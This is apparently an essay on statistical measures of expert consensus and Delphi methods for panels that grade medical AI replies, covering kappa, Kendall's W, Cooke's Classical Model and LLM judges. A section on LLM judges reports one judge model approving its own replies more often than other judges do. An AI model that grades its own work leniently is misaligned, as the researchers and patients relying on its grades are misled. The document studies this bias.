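Suppose one doctor rates three replies 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 7, 8 and 9. Both put the replies in the same order, so Kendall's W is 1, its maximum, although the first doctor considers all three inappropriate and the second considers all three appropriate.

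The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. If one doctor always rates items lower than another by the same amount, a version that ignores differences in strictness gives the pair a 1. A version that counts strictness as disagreement could give them 0.05 if the gap is large. Researchers can also report the correlation for one rater or for the average of the whole panel. A correlation of 0.30 for one rater becomes about 0.79 for the average of nine, so a reader needs to know which version a study used.

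Kappa makes its correction for chance with this formula:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two doctors check 100 AI replies and each marks four as dangerous, with no overlap. They agree that the other 92 are safe, so their observed agreement is 92%, even though they never agree that a reply is dangerous. The agreement expected by chance is about 92.3%, so kappa is −0.04.

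Kappa also depends on how varied the ratings are. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked German patients awaiting a knee replacement to rate 19 possible goals of the operation, then rate them again within two weeks. On a nine-point scale, 68% of the second ratings matched the first exactly and weighted kappa was 0.78. When the researchers merged the nine points into three bands, 91% matched but kappa fell to 0.58. Most ratings were in the top band, so chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement.

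The choice of measure can also affect how much the panel appears to have converged. *Quantifying the development of agreement among experts in Delphi studies* (2013) reports simulations in which different measures gave different levels of agreement, and different amounts of change between rounds, for the same data. The paper recommends that researchers explain their choice of measure and report its value for every round.

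### A finished index with a Kendall's W of 0.13

The expert panel for the 2026 quality index for health-consultation AI scored high on some measures but low on Kendall's W. The index's criteria for grading chatbots include the accuracy of treatment recommendations and whether the chatbot invents facts. Sixteen Chinese experts in the first round, and 15 in the second, rated each criterion from 1 to 5 for importance, feasibility (how easily a tester could collect the data) and sensitivity (how much the criterion affects the assessment). Kendall's W was 0.14 to 0.20 in the first round and 0.13 to 0.17 in the second. The researchers then finalised the index, with 28 detailed criteria under ten broader ones.

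They took the P values, all 0.001 or less, as a sign of high agreement. But a low P value is only evidence that the experts' rankings were more alike than random ones would be. With about 15 experts and 37 criteria, any Kendall's *W* above roughly 0.1 is statistically significant. For *m* experts, the average correlation between two experts' rankings is approximately (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), which is only 0.07 for 15 experts and a *W* of 0.13.

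W was low because the experts hardly agreed on which criteria mattered more, although they agreed that all of them were worth having. In the second round, every criterion averaged more than 4 out of 5 on all three scales. When nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5, small and partly random differences determine the ranking.

That's good enough for a checklist, but the index also has weights: 0.4781 for ethics and compliance, 0.4112 for consultation ability and 0.1107 for user experience. These came from a separate exercise in which experts compared the criteria in pairs. The researchers report that the comparisons passed a consistency test after the software automatically adjusted them. This test checks whether comparisons fit together (someone who puts A above B and B above C should put A above C), so passing it isn't evidence that the experts agreed with each other.

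To stay in the index, a criterion was supposed to have a mean of at least 3.5 and a coefficient of variation below 0.25. This test is lenient when ratings are high. If ten of 15 experts rate a criterion 5 and the other five rate it 3, the mean is 4.3 and the coefficient is 0.23, so the criterion passes even though a third of the panel considers it only moderately important. The coefficient also depends on the direction of the scale. If 1 had meant "very important" and 5 "not important", the same opinions would have produced a coefficient of 0.59.

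The researchers did not apply the rule strictly in the first round. Six criteria exceeded the limit on variation, but the researchers kept them for the second round, where all six passed. They removed seven others that had all met the rule, including two for "poor feasibility", though the experts had rated their feasibility 4.19 out of 5. Some removals were sensible because criteria overlapped, and the researchers had said they would also consider comments and discuss the results. But readers can't tell from the published statistics why a criterion was included in the index or left out.

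The researchers also report an "authority coefficient" of 0.84 and a response rate of 100% in both rounds, but neither figure measures agreement. The coefficient averages the experts' own ratings of their familiarity with the subject and of the basis for their judgements. An expert who is only "generally familiar" with the subject but claims to rely heavily on experience and theory scores 0.75, above the 0.7 that the researchers treat as high authority. One of the 16 experts did not answer the second round, despite the reported 100% response rate.

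The researchers write that opinions converged between rounds. The largest coefficient of variation fell from 0.27 to 0.21, which supports some convergence. Kendall's W for importance also fell, from 0.20 to 0.13, which would normally indicate less agreement. This is weak evidence against convergence, because the list had changed and similar criteria are harder to rank. Without a comparison group, we can't tell what caused any convergence.

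### The scale and the threshold can decide the result

Lange and colleagues had their patients rate every goal on three scales, in random order. The table shows how many goals reached consensus among the same 87 people.

| Scale | Ratings that counted towards consensus | Goals above 75%, first survey | Goals above 70%, first survey | Goals above 70%, second survey | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
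| Three points | "Main goal" | 14 | 15 | 15 | 12% |
| Five points | "Very important" | 6 | 9 | 13 | 25% |
| Nine points | 7, 8 or 9 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 32% |

With a 75% threshold, the five-point scale produced fewer than half as many consensus goals as either of the other scales. One reason is that only the top point on the five-point scale counted toward consensus, compared with the top three on the nine-point scale. A patient who thought a goal was fairly important could help it pass by rating it 7 on the nine-point scale, but a rating of "somewhat important" on the five-point scale did not count.

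Remus, Smith and Wuytack (2021), in *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, found the opposite. They randomly assigned 205 people to rate possible outcomes for research on pelvic pain around pregnancy on either a five-point or a nine-point scale. After three rounds, 24 outcomes had reached consensus on the five-point scale and 11 on the nine-point scale. Here, though, the top two points of the five-point scale counted as support, so someone answering at random would have supported an outcome 40% of the time, compared with 33% on the nine-point scale. In the German survey, the figures would have been 20% and 33%. The number of points on a scale therefore matters less than how many of them count as support and what the labels say.

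All five outcomes that a later meeting chose had reached consensus on the five-point scale, and four had on the nine-point scale. Remus and colleagues count this in favour of the five-point scale. However, the five-point scale produced a list of 24 outcomes and the nine-point scale a list of 11, so the five-point list was more likely to contain any particular outcome. The meeting had also voted on the two lists combined.

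Schifano and Niederberger reviewed 287 health Delphi studies and found no agreement on the consensus threshold. The most common choice was 70%, used in 87 studies, followed by 80% in 67 and 75% in 49. Thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%. In 12% of the studies, readers couldn't tell which points on the scale counted toward the threshold. Barrios and colleagues recommend 75%, but their recommendation doesn't resolve the disagreement.

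Only 36% of the studies reported defining consensus beforehand, while 3% defined it afterwards and 61% did not report when they defined it. Researchers who set the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that their favoured items pass. The fever advice, for example, reaches consensus under the 75% rule but not under an 80% rule. These 287 studies may make the field look better than it is, because the reviewers had already excluded 194 others that did not make clear how they defined consensus or whether they had run a real Delphi.

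### Stable answers and stopping rules

Stability means that panellists give the same answers from one round to the next. A panel can have either stability or agreement without the other. For example, if three cardiologists disagree with six general physicians and everyone repeats their ratings exactly in the next round, the panel is stable but has not agreed.

Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, found that a small panel could agree on a statement without ranking its importance consistently between rounds, and could rank a statement fairly consistently without agreeing on it. Over three rounds, twelve students of nursing, occupational therapy and physiotherapy rated their agreement with eight statements about teamwork and ranked them by importance. By the last round everyone agreed with statement 4, and its importance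 rankings had the second-smallest spread, but weighted kappa between each student's rankings of it in rounds two and three was only 0.49. A third of the students still disagreed with statement 3, yet the kappa for its ranking was 0.75.

Missing panellists can make opinions look unstable. Agreement with statement 3 went from 58% to 70% and back to 59%, but two students had skipped the second round, and both disagreed with the statement in the third. If they had also disagreed in the second round, agreement would have been 7 out of 12, or 58%, almost the same as in the other two rounds. Holey and colleagues also reworded some statements between rounds to bring the students closer to consensus, so the students weren't always rating the same sentence in each round.

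Some researchers assess stability with a chi-squared test that compares the overall pattern of answers in two rounds. Holey and colleagues object that this tests whether the answers are independent of the round, not whether the panellists' answers are stable. If two doctors move from 3 to 8 and two others move from 8 to 3, the totals for each score stay the same even though four doctors changed their answers.

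The McNemar test does follow individuals, by comparing how many cross a cutoff in each direction. *Entrustment in physician-patient communication*, a study of how to assess trainee doctors, treated a P value above 0.05 as a sign of stability. For the fever advice, two panellists crossed from below 7 to 7 and nobody crossed back, which gives a P value of 0.5, so the item would count as stable in the round that changed its result. With a panel of nine, even five people crossing in the same direction gives a P value of 0.06, so a P value above 0.05 can't show that a panel this small was stable.

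*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* warns that nobody yet knows whether stability is a valid reason to stop. Schifano and Niederberger found that only 9% of studies stopped when answers were stable, while 30% stopped after a planned number of rounds and 23% when they reached consensus. Some studies used more than one of these rules, and in 46% the reason for stopping was unclear. Stopping at consensus can inflate the number of items that pass, as does returning only the disputed items to the panel.

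### Convergence among experts who know nothing

The two panellists who changed their rating of the fever advice may have read a comment pointing out that the AI had told the parent when to call a doctor, noticed this themselves on a second reading, or gone along with the median. The figures in the first table would be the same in all three cases.

A conformity index measures how far panellists move towards the group. A simple one divides the distance they closed by their initial distance from the median. For the fever advice, the ratio is 3 out of 12, or 0.25. This figure doesn't show that two panellists moved all the way, four didn't move and three were already at the median. The index can't show that conformity caused the movement, because it also counts corrections prompted by a good comment. More movement towards the group doesn't always bring more agreement, according to *The effects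 of feeding back experts’ own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, which developed two such indices.

Simulations can isolate conformity, because the researcher decides why the ratings move. In 2015 Birko, Dove and Özdemir, in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated three-round panels whose first ratings were random numbers from 1 to 10. These experts knew nothing and had no reasons to exchange. After each round, the program looked for clusters of ratings and moved every expert towards the nearest one:

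new rating = *g* × cluster mean + (1 − *g*) × old rating

The program rounded the result to a whole number. At *g* = 0 nobody changes their answer, and at *g* = 1 everyone adopts the cluster's mean. Birko and colleagues varied *g*, the number of experts (6 to 50) and the number of questions (6 to 40) one at a time, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The table gives the largest difference each factor made to the typical value of each measure, as a fraction of the measure's whole range. For the interquartile range, the whole range is the nine-point length of the scale.

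| Measure | Conformity | Number of experts | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.504 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Conger's kappa | 0.501 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Share of pairs giving the same rating | 0.480 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Share giving the most popular rating | 0.429 | 0.116 | 0.004 |
| Share of pairs in the same cluster | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| Share of questions with a unanimous rating | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
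| Share in the most popular cluster | 0.200 | 0.130 | 0.008 |
| Share of pairs together at either end of the scale | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Interquartile range | 0.083 | 0.396 | 0.000 |

Conformity alone moved both versions of kappa, which here compare many raters at once, by half their range. All of this convergence was artificial, because there was nothing to learn. Kappa's correction for chance did not remove it, because it accounts for accidental matches between independent raters, and these raters were copying one another. The share in the most popular cluster, which spans three points, is the measure closest to a typical percentage rule. It moved by 20 percentage points, enough to take an item from 56% to 76%.

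The number of questions had little effect. The number of experts mattered most for the interquartile range, which differed by up to 3.6 points on the scale, probably because random raters form several clusters in a large panel but may form only one or two in a small one.

Conformity can still shrink the interquartile range. In Birko and colleagues' simulation, experts moved to the nearest cluster, so those at opposite ends of the scale stayed apart. Real panellists often see a single median and move towards it. For the fever advice, two such moves reduced the range from 2 to 0 by one method of calculation. The simulation also left out written comments, which Birko and colleagues acknowledge are important in changing real panellists' minds.

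### What a group without feedback can separate

The patients in the German survey received no feedback, yet the number of goals above the 70% consensus threshold on the five-point scale rose from 9 to 13. If they had seen a group summary between the two surveys, researchers could easily have attributed the increase to it. Including a randomised comparison group that receives no feedback prevents that mistake.

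Suppose nine panellists rate 60 replies. For each panellist, a random 30 come back with the group's ratings and comments, and the other 30 come back with only the panellist's own first rating. The facilitator adds up the distances from each item's first-round median. (These totals are invented.)

| Items returned | Round one | Round two | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With group feedback | 360 | 270 | 90 (25%) |
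| Without it | 360 | 320 | 40 (11%) |

About 40 of the 90 points would have disappeared without feedback, as panellists reconsidered or corrected slips, and feedback accounts for the other 50. The facilitator should measure distances in both rounds from the first-round median, because a shift in the median would change the distances even of panellists who didn't change their ratings.

This comparison separates the effect of feedback from that of a second look, but the 50 points may still include both learning and conformity. A third set of items, returned with the group's ratings but no comments, would help separate the two. If the ratings alone closed 45 of the 50 points, the comments contributed little and conformity is the more likely explanation. If they closed only 10, most of the movement depended on the comments. One item can't support this calculation, since two people could change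 their minds about a fever for many reasons.

### Fixing the rule before the first rating

Lange and colleagues, like other researchers, call for Delphi studies to register their analysis plans in advance. The plan for a panel that grades AI can be short.

1. Write down the consensus rule. It should name the scale, the points that count, the share required and the treatment of missing answers.
2. Fix the number of rounds. Two are enough for most grading, and Schifano and Niederberger recommend no more than three.
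3. Keep every first-round rating under the panellist's code, including those of people who later leave.
4. Report every item in every round, including any that the facilitator removed or reworded.
5. Allow "no consensus" as a result.

The facilitator needs to decide how to count missing answers because the choice can change the result. Suppose five of nine panellists rate a reply 7 or more, two rate it lower and two choose "cannot judge". Support is 71% of those who gave a rating but 56% of the whole panel, so under a 70% rule the reply passes only if the missing answers are excluded. Either method is defensible if the facilitator chose it beforehand, but counting the whole panel is safer when panellists may have chosen "cannot judge" because they lacked expertise.

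A complete rule for the fever advice might read: "After two rounds, a reply counts as appropriate if at least seven of the nine panellists rate it from 7 to 9. A panellist who chooses 'cannot judge' or does not answer still counts as one of the nine. A reply counts as inappropriate if at least seven rate it from 1 to 3. All other replies have no consensus." The fever advice still passes in round two under this rule, but the published record would include its first-round ratings and the ratings of 3 and 4 that did not change between rounds, so readers could see how narrowly it passed.

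For a team that has promised a finished test, the hardest step is reporting that the panel didn't reach consensus. *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies* (von der Gracht, 2012) reviews how researchers had measured consensus since the 1960s and points out that consensus isn't the aim of the technique. A facilitator who can't report "no consensus" has to add rounds, loosen the threshold or reword the item until it passes. If the panel remains split on whether a feverish toddler needs to see a doctor that day, the test shouldn't mark an AI wrong for choosing either side. The researchers can leave the question out of the score and publish the split, along with the number of other questions they left out for the same reason.

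## Testing whether consensus reflects evidence

A panel can fix its consensus rule in advance, report every round in full and still agree on a wrong answer. To detect this, the facilitator must compare the panel's verdicts with something the panel did not produce. Patient outcomes and tissue diagnoses provide the strongest comparison, followed by hidden items with known answers, replicate panels and a blinded review of the evidence panellists cited. Published guidelines provide the weakest comparison, since they are often written by another panel.

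### Patient outcomes and tissue diagnoses

*Underuse of coronary revascularization procedures in patients considered appropriate candidates for revascularization* (Hemingway et al., 2001) compared a panel's ratings with patients' later outcomes. Nine experts rated how appropriate bypass surgery or angioplasty was for diseased heart arteries in different situations, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then followed 2,552 patients at three London hospitals for a median of 30 months. The patients' doctors chose treatments without regard to the ratings, so some patients had the procedure the panel favoured and others did not.

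Bypass was appropriate for 1,353 patients by the panel's ratings, but 26% of them received only medicines. At any point during follow-up, the patients who received only medicines were about four times as likely to die or have a non-fatal heart attack as those who had the operation (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.9). Angioplasty was appropriate for 908 patients, and the 34% who received only medicines had about twice the odds of angina, or chest pain from the heart, at follow-up. Outcomes were related to the ratings across the whole scale. Cardiovascular Business reports a similar result from Ontario, where Dennis Ko and colleagues found that patients rated appropriate for a procedure did worse if they didn't have one.

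Neither study assigned treatments at random. Surgeons may refuse to operate on patients with failing lungs, who are more likely to die whatever the treatment, and this would make surgery look better than it is. In *Underuse of Coronary Revascularization Procedures*, a letter about the London study, Modest (2001) asked what the panel's criteria were based on. If the experts took them from trials that had already shown who lives longer after a bypass, the patients' outcomes mostly confirm those trials. The outcomes tell us less about how well experts judge questions that no trial has settled, and an AI-grading panel usually gets questions of that kind.

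Whether a panel's consensus matches the evidence also depends on which outcome is measured. Relias Media's *Medical Therapy vs. Revascularization* describes a randomised trial in which 6.3% of patients assigned to angioplasty died or had a heart attack, compared with 3.3% of those assigned to medicines. The procedure itself caused some of the heart attacks. A panel that rated angioplasty appropriate for such patients could be right about its effect on angina but wrong about its effect on heart attacks.

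An outcome check may also support a panel's high ratings but not its low ones. In *Association between appropriateness of coronary revascularization and quality of life*, patients for whom revascularization was rated appropriate gained more from it than from medicines. But patients for whom it was rated uncertain or inappropriate also reported a better quality of life after the procedure, though in fewer respects. These findings weakened when the researchers allowed for missing data. If they hold, the criteria were better at identifying patients who should have the procedure than patients who shouldn't, and a test that penalised an AI every time it recommended a procedure rated inappropriate would be too harsh.

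Nobody can give patients an AI's bad advice to see who is harmed, so a panel that grades AI has to rely on old records. For the gabapentin reply, researchers could compare how often older patients with poor kidney function fell after starting on 300 mg three times a day or on 100 mg at night. If doctors had given the higher dose mainly to sturdier patients, it would look safer than it is. The comparison also needs many patients, because one patient who didn't fall on the higher dose may just have been lucky.

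A biopsy can show whether a mole is a melanoma, but a pathologist still has to interpret it. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which the average kappa for agreement between observers was only about 0.5. A panel that contradicts the biopsy report on a borderline mole may therefore be disagreeing with one pathologist's opinion. At least two pathologists should read each sample without knowing the panel's answer. Even then, biopsies can test the panel's answers only for moles that looked suspicious enough for someone to remove.

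### Forty hidden answers

A known-answer item has a correct answer established independently of the panel, for example by a later scan that settled the diagnosis or by an official dosing table. The facilitator mixes these items in with the others, in the same format, and doesn't reveal the answers until the last round is over.

In an invented test, 20 panellists judge whether each of 40 such replies is safe. For simplicity, 12 panellists side with the majority on every item in round one, and 17 in round two.

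| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the majority | 60% | 85% |
| Items on which the majority is right | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Correct answers by individual panellists | 440 of 800 (55%) | 540 of 800 (67.5%) |
| Items with consensus under a 75% rule | 0 | 40 |
| Items with consensus on the wrong answer | 0 | 10 |

The majority was right on 30 of the 40 items. On each of those, five panellists changed from wrong to right, for a total of 150 improvements. On each of the other ten, five changed from right to wrong, for a total of 50 mistakes. Three-quarters of the changes were for the better, and the average panellist became more accurate. This gain doesn't show that panellists learned from the comments, because they would have done just as well by copying the majority without reading any.

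The panel's own verdicts did not improve. Agreement rose equally on right and wrong items, so the increase can't help a reader tell them apart. It also made the result more dangerous to use, because the panel had reached no consensus on any item before and now has ten wrong answers that meet the consensus rule.

If the panellists had been learning from one another's reasons, some of the ten wrong verdicts should have become correct in the second round. The facilitator should count changes in both directions, because the number of correct verdicts would also stay at 30 if three changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong.

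Forty items give only a rough estimate. A panel that gets 30 right (75%) could have a true accuracy from 60% to 86% on similar items. Questions with established answers also tend to be easier than the disputed ones that need a panel, so 75% may overstate the panel's accuracy on the real items. The test is harder if it includes some items where the familiar answer is wrong, like the usual gabapentin dose for a patient with poor kidney function. Someone outside the panel should also check the answer key, because a dosing table may have changed since the facilitator copied it.

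### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Researchers can also use known-answer items to decide how much each expert's opinion counts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, the Classical Model, in the 1980s. Experts estimate the quantities the researchers want to know and answer calibration questions from the same field, whose true values the researchers can check. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, and the true value should fall below these 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively.

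Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that two scores determine an expert's weight. The calibration score measures whether the true values fall where the expert's percentages imply. They should fall below the low number 5% of the time, between the low and middle numbers 45%, between the middle and high numbers 45%, and above the high number 5%. If *p*ᵢ are these expected shares, *s*ᵢ the actual shares and *N* the number of questions, the researchers calculate

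2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. Suppose there are 20 questions. For one expert, the true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 times in the four ranges, exactly as expected, so the result is 0 and the score is 1. Another expert is overconfident and gives ranges that are too narrow, so the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. The result is then 12.4 and the score is about 0.006.

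The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test experts before relying on them. Overall, combining the experts' judgments with weights based on performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting everyone equally.

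Much of this evidence is circular. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one of the 33 studies, but it was tested on the same questions used to set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the calibration questions and checks them on the rest. With ten questions, that may leave five to tell the experts apart and five to test the result, which is few for either purpose. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, discusses several attempts by other authors to run such tests and the dispute over them.

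In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) randomly scrambled the expert panels from 49 studies to test whether differences in experts' performance were just luck. If luck explained the differences, the scrambled panels should have varied as much as the real ones, but they did not. Most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and collaborators, who have more reason than most to want the method to work.

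The method suits AI grading less well than it suits estimates of physical quantities. An appropriateness rating of 7 has no true value to check it against, and the doctor who knows the most drug doses isn't necessarily the best judge of whether an 82-year-old should accept drowsiness to reduce pain. The weights can also make a balanced panel unbalanced. If the two experts in the example had equal information scores, the well-calibrated one would get 99.4% of the weight, and the combined answer would be almost entirely that expert's opinion.

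Simple right-or-wrong items distinguish panellists poorly. If nine equally good doctors each have a 75% chance of answering each item correctly, the best will typically score about 34 out of 40 and the worst about 26 by luck alone, so a facilitator who weighted the nine by those scores would be rewarding chance. With 40 items, it's safer to use the results to judge the panel as a whole and to look more closely at anyone who does far worse than the rest.

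### Second panels, cited evidence and guidelines

When the correct answers aren't known, a replicate panel can still show how much the verdicts depend on who took part, as it did for Duggan and colleagues' chest radiographs and Shekelle and colleagues' operations. Disagreement between the two panels also gives a minimum error rate. Suppose they give opposite verdicts on 12 of 60 replies, and each reply is either safe or unsafe. One panel must be wrong about each of those 12, so together they have made at least 12 mistakes in 120 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 10%. Agreement doesn't give a maximum error rate, because both panels can make the same mistake. A different facilitator should write the second panel's materials, in case the first panel's case description was misleading.

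A blinded review checks the reasons behind a verdict. The facilitator gives a reviewer the sources that panellists cited, but not their ratings or the final result. The reviewer records whether each source exists, whether it supports the panellist's claim and whether it applies to the patient in question. A reviewer who knew that eight of nine panellists had approved a reply might judge a weak source more leniently if it supported approval.

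A verdict can pass this check even if it rests on incomplete evidence. In the heart tablet case, the manufacturer's warning about kidney damage and the cardiologist's memory of four patients who never restarted their tablets may both be accurate, but neither shows how often each problem occurs. The reviewer should therefore also search for evidence that nobody cited, and should count nine panellists who cite the same trial as one source.

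Comparing a panel's verdicts with a guideline is quick, but it often means comparing one panel with another. *Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Utilization and Appropriateness across the United States* describes how an expert panel produced the American criteria for bypass and angioplasty by rating 198 scenarios from 1 to 9. If a new panel matched those criteria, that would show that two groups of specialists agree, and some members of the new panel would probably have read the criteria already.

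*Overuse and underuse of cardiovascular diagnostic and therapeutic procedures for community-dwelling adults* notes that researchers often treat guidelines as a marker of appropriate care even though their quality varies. Guidelines also go out of date. The American criteria replaced "inappropriate" with the milder "rarely appropriate" in 2013, so an AI that recommended a procedure in this category would look worse against the older wording. For each recommendation, the facilitator should record the date and whether it rests on trials or expert opinion. A panel needs a good explanation for contradicting a recommendation based on a recent trial, but it may know more than a committee that gave its opinion ten years ago.

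### Scoring without a single correct answer

Sometimes the experts remain divided after all these checks. A majority label then hides the division from anyone who uses the test, because votes of six to four and ten to nil produce the same label. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes this point about bone marrow cells, which trained pathologists classify differently. An accuracy of 94% against such labels doesn't mean the AI is right about the patient 94% of the time.

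Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, propose keeping raters' disagreement in the score and distinguish two sources of it. Annotation uncertainty comes from mistakes, inexperience or too few raters, and better labelling can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from missing information, such as whether a rash in a photograph itches, and adding raters won't remove it.

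Their method replaces the single correct label with many possible sets of probabilities for the diagnoses, all consistent with what the doctors said. It then counts how often the AI's answer is the most probable diagnosis. Suppose three doctors call a rash eczema and two call it psoriasis. Under a majority vote, an AI that answers "eczema" scores 1 and one that answers "psoriasis" scores 0. A simple version of the method, which starts by treating every split of opinion as equally likely, gives scores of about 0.66 and 0.34.

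With 30 doctors for eczema and 20 for psoriasis, the scores become 0.92 and 0.08, although the doctors are divided in the same proportion. Annotation uncertainty has fallen because the larger sample makes it much clearer which diagnosis most doctors favour, but the photograph is as ambiguous as before. The facilitator should therefore publish the 60% to 40% split as well as the score.

Stutz and colleagues applied their method to photographs of skin conditions that dermatologists had labeled with ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Much of the dataset had significant uncertainty, and the usual scoring severely overestimated the AI's performance. An AI's score could also change by several percentage points depending on how reliable the researchers assumed the doctors to be, which was enough to affect which model ranked higher. Nobody knows the correct level of reliability to assume, so researchers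 should report results for several. *STABLEVAL* (2026) takes a related approach that also estimates how strict or lenient each rater is.

These methods record what the experts believed, including their mistakes. Seven of the nine panellists approved the gabapentin reply, so an AI that recommended the dangerous dose would still earn most of the marks. The model Stutz and colleagues use also assumes that raters answer independently. Panellists no longer do so after feedback, so a Delphi panel should use its first-round ratings for this kind of score.

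### LLM judges as an outside check

LLM judges can grade thousands of replies in the time a panel takes to grade a few, so researchers increasingly use them in place of doctors or to check them. Wu and colleagues used 1,410 labels from three physicians to test how well NOHARM's automated grader matches an AI's recommendations to the rated options. The average kappa between the grader and the physicians was 0.804, slightly above the 0.784 among the physicians.

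This is good evidence that the grader can detect whether a reply contains an action on the list, but it doesn't show whether the physicians rated the action correctly. If they had wrongly rated 300 mg of gabapentin three times a day as an 8, a perfect grader would reward that dose every time it appeared in the AI's reply.

Without a list of rated actions, LLM judges have to use their own standard for a good reply. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested how well they do this by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and having four language models reply to what remained. A good reply would point out the missing information, ask a question or qualify its advice. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of them without knowing which model had written each reply or how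 the LLM judges had judged it.

All four judges, each a model from a different company, approved 31 of those 50 replies. The stricter clinician approved only 23 of the 31 (74%) and thought the rest were too confident. The more lenient clinician approved 26 (84%).

The clinicians also disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 replies, so some of the gap reflects one clinician's high standards. But the judges' disagreements with the stricter clinician went mostly in one direction. GPT-5.5, for example, approved 17 replies that the clinician rejected and rejected only one that the clinician approved. Many of the shortened messages were also odd, since 24 of the 33 different ones behind this sample broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered as they stood.

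Combining the judges didn't clearly help. When a reply passed if at least two of the four judges approved it, kappa for agreement with the stricter clinician was 0.30. Requiring all four to approve raised kappa to 0.56, but Grok 4.3 alone reached 0.55. The uncertainty is wide enough that a larger study could change the ranking.

Afrasyab also found signs that models favour their own work. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. About ten points of that difference remained after adjusting for GPT-5.5's general leniency, though for this one model the remainder could be chance. GPT-5.5's replies ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge and third when all four judges were used.

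Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, found no such favouritism when three LLM judges scored diagnoses from the Johannesburg hospital cases. Those judges were given the expert panel's diagnosis as the correct answer, which probably made favouritism less likely.

Rouillard and colleagues also had second panels of experts rescore 30 of the diagnoses. They counted a severe error whenever the original panel considered a diagnosis dangerous and another rater scored it at least three points safer on a five-point scale. The combined LLM judges made this error in 4.2% of dangerous cases and the second panels in 16.7%. The panels' figure is based on no more than two diagnoses, so it is weak evidence that the judges are safer than doctors.

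An "error" here also means a disagreement with the original panel, which wasn't always right. In one case, the panel rated an AI's diagnosis as dangerous, saying it omitted tuberculosis, but the AI had included it. At least one LLM judge scored the diagnosis as much safer, and the study counted this as a severe error.

In Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), five language models scored 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm, without any labels from physicians. One of the five had also written all the answers. The median of the five scores decided whether an answer was "critical", and 13.4% of answers to questions in the style of the American licensing exam were rated critical. The judges' scores differed widely, with one scoring social harm at about twice the group's average and another scoring factual harm at 0.4 times the average. A median keeps one unusual judge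 from deciding the result, but it can't show that the middle score is right. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa accept that medical professionals still need to check whether the flagged answers are unsafe.

### Language models in place of the panel

In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) repeated a Delphi study with language models in place of the human panel. In the original study, 24 experts predicted how AI would change pathology by 2030 and reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3, which date from 2024 or earlier and are now very old. They asked each model every question five times at each of three temperature settings, which control how much its answers vary.

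Every model reached consensus on more questions than the experts did, at every temperature. At temperature 0, Llama 3 reached consensus on all 180 questions, including the 39 on which the experts had not agreed. But a model at temperature 0 is set up to give nearly the same answer each time, so five of its answers are more like one doctor's repeated answers than the judgments of a five-person panel. The models also received no feedback between rounds. Pantanowitz and colleagues themselves warn that the higher consensus reflects a model's internal consistency and isn't evidence that its answers are more valid.

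They are less cautious about temperature, concluding that raising it brought the models closer to the experts. They base this on fewer questions showing a statistically significant difference at the higher temperature. But more varied answers make a difference harder to detect, especially with only five answers. The share of questions on which ChatGPT-4's median matched the experts' barely rose, from 46.1% at temperature 0 to 46.7% at 0.7.

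İçöz and Kocabay (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a clinical tool*, found the same excess of agreement when they ran ChatGPT-4 three times on 38 statements about tinnitus (ringing in the ears) and compared the results with a Delphi panel's. ChatGPT and the panel both reached consensus on 21 statements, and neither did on seven. On the other ten, only one of them reached consensus, more often ChatGPT. A facilitator who used a model this way could wrongly conclude that a real dispute had been settled.

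### What a match between model and panel is worth

A model's agreement with the panel could reasonably count as outside evidence. A model that isn't shown the panel's ratings can't drift towards them, and it faces no social pressure from colleagues. Models from different companies also seem to make somewhat different mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that combinations of models from several companies gave better medical advice than a single company's models reviewing their own work.

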